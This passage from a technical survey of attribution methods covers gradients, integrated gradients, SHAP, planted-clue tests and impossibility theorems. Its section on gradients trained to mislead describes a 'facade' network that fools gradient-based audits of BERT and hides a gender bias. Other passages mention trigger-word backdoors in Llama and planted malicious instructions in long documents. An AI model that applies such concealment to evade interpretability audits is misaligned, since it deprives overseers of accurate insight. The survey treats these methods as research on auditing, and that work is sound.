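On the LSTM trained on long reviews, gradient × input found all the single-token clues but only 35% of the tokens in the harder context clue. A reader would have had to go down to rank 212 on average to find both tokens of the context clue, compared with 161 in a random order. One of the two may often have received a negative score, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking.

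On BERT, how the gradient was reduced to a single score per token mattered more than whether the measure was absolute or relative. The gradient's length identified about 98% of the clue tokens and its mean about 42%, although both use the same derivatives. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, had found only 12 to 13% of single planted tokens in a similar test.

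A study without planted clues suggests that gradient × input also does poorly because of cancellation. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, multiplied each derivative by its embedding number but took the length of the resulting vector instead of summing its entries. In deletion tests on four sentiment datasets, this score performed much like the plain gradient's length. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

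Gradient × input also depends on where the embedding's zero lies. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two image networks that compute the same function, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical, but their gradient × input scores differ because shifting the input by a constant c adds c times the gradient to the score. Black is a natural reference point for images, but it is much less clear what a zero embedding represents.

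### Grammatical agreement in language models

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) tested models that predict the next word, and used grammar to determine which words should score highest. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the verb should be "are" because "companies" is plural. "U.S." and "Europe" are singular and would favour "is". If the model chooses the plural verb, the highest-scoring noun should be plural, and if it wrongly chooses the singular, the highest-scoring noun should be singular. A second task used the gender of pronouns and the people they might refer to.

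The choice of verb also depends on other words. For example, "polling station" makes the verb "vote" likely, whether singular or plural. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's last layer with one trained to output only the number or gender, so that the scores would reflect only agreement.

The table shows the percentage of cases that passed for a 16-layer transformer and a three-layer LSTM. Random scores pass about half the time. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input (30 in this study) before multiplying it by the embedding.

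| Model and method | Number, newspaper text | Number, artificial sentences | Gender, documents | Gender, artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, gradient length | 60 | 67 | 51 | 48 |
| Transformer, gradient × input | 55 | 72 | 67 | 78 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad × input | 84 | 90 | 96 | 99 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73 | 85 | 83 | 81 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 68 | 64 | 46 | 68 |
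| LSTM, gradient × input | 45 | 30 | 29 | 40 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad × input | 78 | 95 | 80 | 98 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 82 | 89 | 59 | 88 |

Gradient length did very well on BERT's planted clues but is close to chance on several of these tasks. Because it has no sign, it can't distinguish nouns that support the prediction from nouns that oppose it. The lack of a sign was also a handicap in the LSTM tests. With a planted clue, no comparable word opposes the prediction, so a large unsigned score is enough to find the clue.

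SmoothGrad is an absolute measure because its scores have no fixed total. On the transformer, it beat integrated gradients in all four tasks. SmoothGrad's averaging helped only when Ding and Koehn kept the sign. When they used gradient length, averaging made little difference on the transformer and usually worsened the LSTM's results.

They also tested whether scores stay similar when words are replaced in ways that shouldn't affect them. In "The nun bought the son a gift because", replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" shouldn't change which positions matter for predicting "she". On the transformer, the correlation between scores before and after such replacements was 0.60 to 0.78 for SmoothGrad and 0.37 to 0.55 for gradient × input. On the LSTM, integrated gradients was the most consistent method, although SmoothGrad had passed more of the agreement tests.

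To compare scores across models, Ding and Koehn trained a four-layer transformer to imitate the 16-layer one. The two models' SmoothGrad scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.69, while their gradient × input scores had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.29. A low correlation is hard to interpret, however, because the smaller model may reach the same prediction in a different way, in which case the scores should differ.

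The agreement test has a similar weakness, because a model may not use the noun that grammatically determines the verb's number. In one sentence with the subject "fact", the smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but every method gave the highest score to the later noun "recovery". Either the methods were wrong or the model got the right answer from the wrong noun. With a planted clue, the accuracy check makes the second explanation much less likely.

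### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that a logit's gradient can change completely while the classifier's predictions stay the same. Add any function g(x) to the logit f_i of every class i:

p̃_i = e^(f_i + g) / Σ_j e^(f_j + g) = (e^g · e^(f_i)) / (e^g · Σ_j e^(f_j)) = p_i

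∇(f_i + g) = ∇f_i + ∇g

The factor e^g cancels, so every probability is unchanged, but every logit's gradient shifts by ∇g, which can point anywhere.

Relative measures have the same problem, because the shift also changes the total they divide among the inputs. For a logit, integrated gradients divides f_i(x) − f_i(baseline). The shift adds g(x) − g(baseline) to that total and g(x) to the total for LRP.

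Suppose "wonderful" adds 2 to the positive logit and "the" adds 5 to both the positive and negative logits. A text with both words has logits of 7 and 5, so the positive class gets a probability of 88%. Without "the", the logits are 2 and 0, and the probability is still 88%. Yet integrated gradients with an empty baseline and leave-one-out both give "the" a score of 5 for the positive logit.

The remedy is to explain a quantity that the shift can't affect, such as a probability or the difference between two logits. In the example, that difference is 2 with or without "the". This problem did not affect the classifiers in the planted-clue test, because their single logit for two classes acts as such a difference. Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend that deletion tests record probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

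*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests with known answers, includes a model in which some inputs add the same amount to every logit. DeepLIFT, a relative method that compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline, had an error of 0.99 on the raw logits. Subtracting each input's average score over all classes reduced the error to zero. Captum, a widely used software library, applied this normalization to the probabilities instead, where it isn't needed, and the error averaged 62.9.

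Such a shift also works in a large trained network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered image classifier whose logit-based heatmaps highlight the upper left corner of every picture, while its probability-based heatmaps are unchanged.

Ordinary training does little to prevent a shared shift, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look sensible. They hypothesize that a logit also acts as a rough estimate of how typical an input is of its class. In their experiments on images, gradients became more informative when training improved this estimate and less informative when training worsened it.

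### Gradients trained to mislead

Using probabilities removes the shared shift, but two functions with nearly equal values can still have very different derivatives. Adding ε·sin(x/ε²) to a function changes its value by at most ε and its derivative by up to 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, these limits are 0.01 and 100.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) exploited this gap in BERT models. They trained a small second network, the facade, to give all classes nearly equal outputs while having large gradients at chosen words, then added its outputs to those of a trained classifier. If the facade's outputs were exactly equal across classes for every input, they would shift all class scores by the same amount and leave the loss gradients they measured unchanged. The facade's influence must therefore come from small differences between classes that change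 sharply with the input.

One facade targeted the first word of the text, and another stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). The table shows how often a targeted word had the highest score before and after the change. The gradient scores are unsigned gradient × input.

| Task and target | Accuracy, % | Gradient: target ranked first, % | Integrated gradients: target ranked first, % |
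|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first word | 92.7 → 92.8 | 8.3 → 99.5 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Sentiment, stop words | 92.7 → 92.2 | 13.9 → 97.2 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Inference between sentences, first word | 90.7 → 90.5 | 0.6 → 98.3 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Inference between sentences, stop words | 90.7 → 90.4 | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Question answering, first word | 77.0 → 77.0 | 0.5 → 49.0 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Question answering, stop words | 77.0 → 73.4 | 12.1 → 40.8 | 7.9 → 13.6 |

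The altered and original models made the same prediction for 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the inference examples. SmoothGrad was almost as easy to mislead as the plain gradient.

The method can also hide a bias. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data that encouraged it to rely on gender. Applying the method lowered the gradient scores of gender pronouns from 15% above the average token's score to 56% below it.

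Wang and colleagues say integrated gradients is resistant because it gives the same scores to models that make the same predictions on every input. Plain gradients also have this property, since functions that agree everywhere have the same derivatives. A more likely reason is that integrated gradients averages derivatives along a path, where steep local slopes tend to cancel. This protection is limited, since integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 48% of cases when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original sentiment model to have small gradients.

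The altered gradients are still correct derivatives, since a tiny change to the first word's embedding does affect the loss more than a tiny change elsewhere. But they no longer indicate what a real edit would do. Wang and colleagues showed this by using the gradients to choose which words to replace. On the original sentiment model, one replacement changed the prediction for 31.7% of the reviews. On the model with the first-word facade, changing the prediction for a similar share took two replacements, because the first replacement was usually made to the first word and had no effect.

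The result shows that good predictions don't guarantee informative gradients, but it is not evidence that the gradients of an untampered model are misleading. To manipulate the gradients, Wang and colleagues needed access to the model's weights and a network trained for the purpose, and ordinary training doesn't reward large gradients at irrelevant words. The planted-clue test is better evidence about untampered models, and in that test BERT's gradient lengths identified nearly every clue. An auditor who doesn't trust a model's developer has more reason to worry and should also use methods that depend only on outputs, such as leave-one-out or LIME, which this facade does not affect.

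### Known answers in larger language models

BERT is small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters. Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. They planted a clue by training two versions of the model to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. One version responded to the trigger more reliably than the other. They then measured what share of the total score each method gave to the trigger word.

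| Method | More reliable version | Less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Shapley values, by a fitted linear model | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Leave-one-out has an advantage here because a single word decides the answer and no other word can replace it. The low scores in the last column may be due more to the model than to the methods. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing a word, so its score of 0.08 suggests that the trigger didn't control this version's output as cleanly as intended. Lee and colleagues did not test gradient length, so it is unclear whether its good results on BERT extend to this model.

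They suggest that integrated gradients failed because its path runs through embeddings that correspond to no real token. *GrAInS* reports that integrated gradients chose influential tokens in language models more reliably than the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. The results are compatible because *GrAInS* compared only gradient methods, and integrated gradients may be better than other gradient methods but still worse than removing words.

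Gradients also did poorly when the clue was a whole passage. *TracLLM* (2025) describes tests of several language models on long documents containing planted malicious instructions. Only 8 to 42% of the passages that a gradient method singled out were planted, compared with 67 to 77% for Shapley values. The gradient method took 5 to 8 seconds per case, and the Shapley values took 8 to 12 minutes.

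Real shortcuts are often weaker than these triggers. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on film reviews, 0.3% of which contained an actor's name that went with one sentiment. Inserting the name linked to negative reviews reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. To avoid choosing a cut-off score, they tested whether the name scored differently from a random name in the same place. Integrated gradients separated the two names less well than LIME did.

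Some recent tests have a less certain answer key. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes prompts made of two segments, with the evidence for the answer in the second. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed to answer correctly, and a method does well if its scores are concentrated on those tokens. The tested model may have used different tokens.

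## Integrated gradients and the cost of a fixed total

In the tests described so far, integrated gradients sometimes did better than plain gradients and sometimes much worse. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to correct a specific fault of gradients, which they illustrate with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x grows from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though the input matters, since the output would be 0 if x were 0. This effect is called saturation, and it may have kept the gradient from reflecting the influence of the word "hate" in the recurrent sentiment model. Leave-one-out gives the correct score of 1 here, but it fails when two words, such as "superb" and "wonderful", can each saturate the output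 alone.

### Adding up derivatives along a path

Integrated gradients uses the derivatives at many points between a baseline x′ and the actual input x. The score of feature i is:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average derivative along the straight line between them. For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

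The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to f(x) − f(x′), because of the chain rule. As α grows, each feature moves at the rate x_i − x′_i, so the output changes at the rate:

df/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. For text, the features are the numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of the feature scores in its embedding.

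A program approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. With too few points, the scores no longer add up to f(x) − f(x′), so comparing their sum with that difference is a useful check. In the example, using only α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1 gives derivatives of 1, 0 and 0 and a score of 0.67.

The chain-rule argument works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, but different paths give different shares. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. They also point out that LRP, unlike integrated gradients, can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

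### Shapley values

Shapley values, which the popular SHAP software estimates, are complete for a different reason. Let v(J) be the output when only the features in the set J are present, and let d be the number of features. The score of feature j is a sum over all sets J that don't contain j:

φ_j = Σ_J [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(J and j) − v(J) )

The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j. In each ordering, the changes from adding features one at a time sum to the output with all features minus the output with none, so the features' average changes have the same sum. Ten words have about 3.6 million orderings, so programs usually estimate the averages from a sample.

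The user must also decide how to represent an absent feature. SHAP commonly fills the gap with values from other examples and averages the outputs, so its baseline is a distribution of inputs. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this from filling the gap with values that are likely given the features still present. With the second method, if "Francisco" is missing after "San", the likely filler is "Francisco", and the output hardly changes. The two methods agree in general only when the features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

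Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide the same output very differently. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole output of 1. Shapley values assign ½ to each input, as in the earlier example where both words were needed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

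### Important words in translation

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, used integrated gradients to find the source words that matter most to a translation. They trained transformers to translate in both directions between English and each of Chinese, French and Japanese, using 1.9 to 35.5 million sentence pairs per language pair. They also tested an older recurrent model on Chinese-to-English translation.

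Integrated gradients was applied to the model's probability for each word of the translation, using a baseline of zero embeddings and 300 integration steps. This gives a score for every pair of a source word and a translated word. When the model translated "It has always taken place." as "Elle a toujours eu lieu.", "always" contributed 0.72 to the probability of "toujours". "It" contributed 0.27 to "Elle" and −0.20 to "a".

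He and colleagues then added up each source word's contributions to the whole translation and put the sums through a softmax. This keeps the ranking of the words but changes the proportions. The contributions of "always" add up to 0.91 and those of "It" to 0.23, a ratio of about four to one, but their final scores are 0.22 and 0.12. The final scores for all the source words add up to 1, but they are no longer each word's share of the probability that the source words added.

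To test the ranking, He and colleagues damaged up to five of the highest-ranked words in each sentence. They deleted the words, set their embeddings to zero, or replaced them with other words of the same part of speech. They measured the damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a translation and a human reference. From Chinese to English, damaging five words chosen by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than damaging random words, and by about 1 point more than damaging words chosen by attention weights. With five embeddings set to zero, the transformer lost 55% of its BLEU score and the recurrent model 64%. Setting embeddings to zero favours a method with a zero baseline, but the words chosen by integrated gradients also lowered BLEU the most when they were deleted or replaced.

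Leave-one-out was better than integrated gradients at choosing a single word to remove, but integrated gradients was better at choosing two or more. Redundant words would produce this pattern, because leave-one-out overlooks them. However, He and colleagues also used a different output for each method. They based leave-one-out on the change in BLEU, which requires a reference translation, and integrated gradients on the model's probabilities for its own translation.

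They also used low scores to look for words the model had failed to translate properly. Ten annotators had marked 553 such words in 178 of 500 Chinese sentences. The table gives F1 scores for how well the lowest-scoring words matched the marked ones. An F1 score is 1 only if a method flags every marked word and no others.

| Method | Lowest 5% flagged | Lowest 10% flagged | Lowest 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
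| Attention weights | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.316 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients was clearly the best of the three, though an F1 score of 0.342 still means many misses or false alarms.

Shares of a fixed total can be added, which makes it easy to compare groups of words. Chinese words that correspond to two or more English words made up 8.7% of the source words but received 14.6% of the importance. From English to Japanese, punctuation made up 9.6% of the words and received 12.0% of the importance. He and colleagues suspect that punctuation helps the model rearrange phrases into Japanese order.

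### Why the total needs a baseline

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that scores can't in general add up to the output if features without any effect must score zero. If a model ignores its input and always outputs 5, every feature must score 0, but the scores would also have to add up to 5. Using a baseline removes the contradiction because the scores then add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is 5 − 5 = 0. LRP starts from the whole output and avoids the problem only because bias terms can absorb part of the relevance.

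The choice of baseline can greatly change the scores. In the investment example, x₁ contributed $105,000 and x₂ contributed $10,000 compared with no investments at all. If the baseline is instead a person who already holds the first investment but not the second, x₁ contributes nothing, x₂ still contributes $10,000, and the total to divide is only $10,000. Both sets of scores are correct, but each divides the difference from its own baseline.

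Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, zero embeddings. But a zero embedding is not a word, and most language models never see one in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a diffusion model whose mask token is a better baseline. The model learns to fill in masked tokens at any position, so the mask token's embedding comes to represent missing information. Models that only predict the next token have no such trained baseline. The planted-clue tests fit this argument. BERT also learns from masked tokens, and integrated gradients found more of the clues in BERT when the baseline was its mask token.

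Results for current next-token prediction models are uneven. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient scores on six language models and two tasks: predicting the last word of an English passage and translating from German to English. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table shows the average fall, so higher numbers are better.

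| Model | Last word: integrated gradients | Last word: gradient × input | Last word: gradient length | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: gradient × input | Translation: gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
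| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

Integrated gradients did much worse than the two absolute measures on Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B, about as well as gradient × input on the Qwen models, and best on Gemma-3 4B's translations. Part of the weakness may be numerical, since Liu and colleagues used only 20 points on the path, while the translation study used 300. They suggest that the best method may depend on a model's architecture.

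Medical data raise a similar problem, since a heart rate of zero does not mean that the measurement is missing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes using as the baseline a counterfactual, an altered version of the patient's data that the model would classify differently. An ideal counterfactual may be unavailable, so the paper also gives an upper limit on the error from using an approximate one. If the model's gradients are bounded and change gradually, this limit is proportional to the distance between the two counterfactuals, but the actual error may not shrink with it.

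### When contributions cancel

Suppose that, compared with an empty review, "brilliant" contributes +5.0 to the positive logit and "boring" contributes −4.9. The logit rises by 0.1 in total. As shares of this total, the contributions are 5,000% and −4,900%.

These percentages add up to 100%, but small changes elsewhere in the text can alter them drastically. If another word contributes −0.05, the total falls to 0.05 and the share of "brilliant" doubles to 10,000%, although its contribution is still +5.0. If that other word contributes −0.2 instead, the total becomes −0.1 and the share of "brilliant" becomes −5,000%.

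He and colleagues' example sentence is a milder case. The contributions to the French word "a" add up to about 0.46, and "has" alone contributes 0.47, or 102% of the total.

The contributions are still meaningful, so it is safer to report them in the units of the output, together with the total. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values, 9.9, gives stable figures of 51% and 49%, but these are not shares of the change in the output.

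### An impossibility theorem

People often want to know what would happen if they changed an input slightly. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may ask whether a model's diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores with a fixed total can be useless for answering such questions.

Two functions of one input show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. The function f(x) = x rises steadily. The function g(x) equals 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that, so it rises to 1.5 and then falls to 1.

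| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

Integrated gradients averages slopes of 3 and −1 for g, which gives 1, the same as for f. Every other complete method must also give 1, because a single input receives the whole total. A user who sees only this score can't tell whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output. The saturating function from the start of this section also has an attribution of 1, but its slope at x = 2 is 0. Integrated gradients is useful for saturated functions because its score includes changes far from the input, but this also makes it unreliable for small changes.

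The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete.** The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, which can be a single input or a distribution.
- **Linear.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

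Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Its other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Sufficiently large networks of rectified linear units meet this second condition.

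Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves one way near the input, for example that its output rises with the feature. The alternative is that it behaves another way, for example that its output falls. The user applies a rule, which may be randomized, to the scores to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability of keeping a true null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one. Each is calculated for the model in the class on which the rule performs worst.

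Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any other rejection rate also gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that no rule based on complete and linear scores can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof changes a model's function far from the input, where the baseline lies, while keeping whatever behaviour is wanted near the input. This can give the feature any chosen score. The function g, for example, would score 10 instead of 1 if its output at the baseline were −9, and its slope at x = 1 could still be −1. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore always be built to have the same score. A rule that uses only the score must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

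Complete and linear scores can also be wrong for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, such a score has a different sign from the slope at x = 1 for between 25% and 50% of these functions. The gradient gives the slope directly, so it is correct for sufficiently small changes.

### Tests on eight datasets

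Training might never produce the models that the proof constructs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and examined 20 test inputs.

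One task was to predict from the score whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it would. The other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered inputs. For images, they did this for ten randomly chosen pixels.

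SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. For integrated gradients, a baseline of all zeros was generally worse than one with every feature at its minimum, though both were often near chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tables. On the images, every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simpler, so derivatives predict their behaviour over a wider range.

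Their alternative is to run the model on altered inputs and look at the results. They consider a model with ten features that vary by 5% and an output that can't change faster than its input. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs may be practical for a few pixels, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

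### What the theorem leaves standing

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that Bilodeau and colleagues test the method on a question it was not designed to answer. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution as a contribution relative to a baseline, and compare it to assigning blame by imagining that a cause was absent. By this definition, an attribution of 1 is correct for both f and g, because replacing the input with the baseline lowers each output by 1. With several features, the shares still don't show how removing one feature would change the output, as in the two-word examples.

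This reply defends the method well, but not how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further knowledge of the model.

Gradients are not a general replacement either, because the effect of a large change has to be measured directly. At x = 1, the slope of g is −1, so a small decrease in the input raises the output, but a decrease all the way to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the saturating function, the gradient of 0 does not show that removing the input would eliminate the output.

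The theorem is also a worst-case result about rich classes of models. If the model is known to be linear, both gradients and complete scores determine its behaviour. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to nearly linear models. They consider complete methods that give unused features a score of zero, treat weighted sums of models consistently and give similar scores to similar models. Any such method's scores differ from the gradient times the distance from the baseline by an amount that shrinks to zero as the model's curvature does. Their upper bound on this difference grows with the number of features, so it may be of little use for text, where a single sentence can have thousands of embedding values.

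None of the eight datasets contained text, and the theorem's idea of a small change doesn't fit words well. An editor can't increase "wonderful" by 10%, but can delete it or replace it with "good", and either edit may be a large step between embeddings. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how well complete methods rank words, a task where He and colleagues had some success. They are stronger evidence against using a positive score to decide which way to adjust a number.

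### Later results and new methods

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the difficulty extends beyond complete methods. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction being explained would have allowed on its own. By this definition, gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

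If a function is exactly linear, its gradient and one output determine it. If it can also have tiny wiggles, its gradient at one point can take any value without noticeably affecting predictions elsewhere. The gradient still predicts the effect of very small changes accurately, but the region where it is accurate can be so small that it contains no other input in a sample.

Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients become informative if they are bounded and can't change too quickly from one input to the next, and that SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth. They recommend supplementing an explanation with information about how stable the model is. Their results concern tabular data.

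*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem. When features are strongly correlated, retraining a model with a new random seed can reverse their ranking, because the model can rely on either of two nearly interchangeable features. The paper proves that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, and is unrelated to the sum of the scores. Averaging over many trained models gives a stable ranking in which the correlated features are tied, but this ranking describes the group of models rather than the one in use.

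Most new versions of integrated gradients change the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several for images. Some first move the features with small gradients, some go from a blurred picture to a sharp one, and others use a generative model to keep the intermediate pictures realistic. Its own method uses a matrix decomposition to introduce the most important structure first. The path matters because a complete method has to include every change in the output along it, even changes far from the input.

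Leaving out the early part of the path would avoid this, but the scores would no longer be complete. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that weighting parts of the path unequally generally breaks completeness. In the saturating function, using only the second half of the path would reduce the score from 1 to 0, because the function rises only in the first half.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, call completeness "both the strength and the burden" of path methods. They demonstrate the burden with a function of two inputs that has a single bump. Moving the bump onto the line between the baseline and the input changed the integrated gradients scores substantially, although the bump was far from the input.

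Reveal-IG follows a path of probability distributions instead of single inputs. For an image, it starts with random noise around a neutral picture. The centre then moves towards the actual picture while the noise decreases. At each step, the method averages the model's output over many noisy pictures and credits each pixel with its share of the change in this average. A bump in the output in one small region has less effect because the early averages cover a wide area.

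Murphy and Shrestha used 1,000 photographs and a standard image classifier to compare the summed scores of random sets of pixels with the change in the output after removing those pixels. Agreement was 0.08 for Reveal-IG, 0.02 for integrated gradients and 0.04 for the best of the other methods, where 1 would be perfect. Reveal-IG is a clear improvement, but its scores still predict very little about the effect of removing a random set of pixels. On three tabular datasets, a version of SHAP did slightly better than Reveal-IG at identifying which features raised or lowered the prediction.

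Reveal-IG took about seven times as long as integrated gradients on images and roughly a thousand times as long on one of the tabular datasets. Its scores add up to the change in the average output, and some noise remains at the end of the path, so the total can differ from the change in the model's output for the actual image.

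## Attention weights in translation models

Attention weights require no extra computation because a transformer computes them anyway, whereas integrated gradients takes dozens or hundreds of extra runs of the network. In machine translation, many researchers have read the weights as a record of which source words the model used for each translated word. But because the weights always add up to 1, they don't measure how much the source matters overall.

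In a translation transformer, an encoder turns each token of the source sentence into a vector, and a decoder generates the translation one token at a time. In each decoder layer, attention heads mix the encoder's vectors and pass the result on. Researchers call this cross-attention.

### From match scores to weights

Before the decoder writes a token, each head compares a query vector q, computed from the decoder's current state, with a key vector k_j for every source token j. Softmax converts these match scores into weights, and the head uses the weights to add up a third set of vectors, the values v_j:

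s_j = q·k_j / √d

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

z = Σ_j α_j · v_j

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and z is the head's output.

If three tokens have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first token loses more than a third of its weight, although its match score is the same. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 also give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. A large weight therefore means that a token matched better than the others, though possibly none of them matched well.

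The weights also leave out the value vectors. In this invented example, a head reads the German words "das Haus" and the token that marks the end of the sentence:

| Source token | Weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 0.8 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.024, 0.032) | 0.04 |
| "Haus" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| "das" | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 |

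"Haus" has an eighth of the end token's weight but adds 12.5 times as much to the head's output. Even the last column covers only one head in one layer, and later layers may amplify what this head adds, cancel it or not use it.

### Where the attention goes in NLLB-200

NLLB-200 is a translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) examined its 600-million-parameter version. This version has 12 decoder layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 192 sets of cross-attention weights for every translated token. They averaged these weights over 1,000 English sentences translated into each of four African languages.

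| Target language | Content tokens | Special tokens, chiefly end of sentence | Punctuation | Language tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
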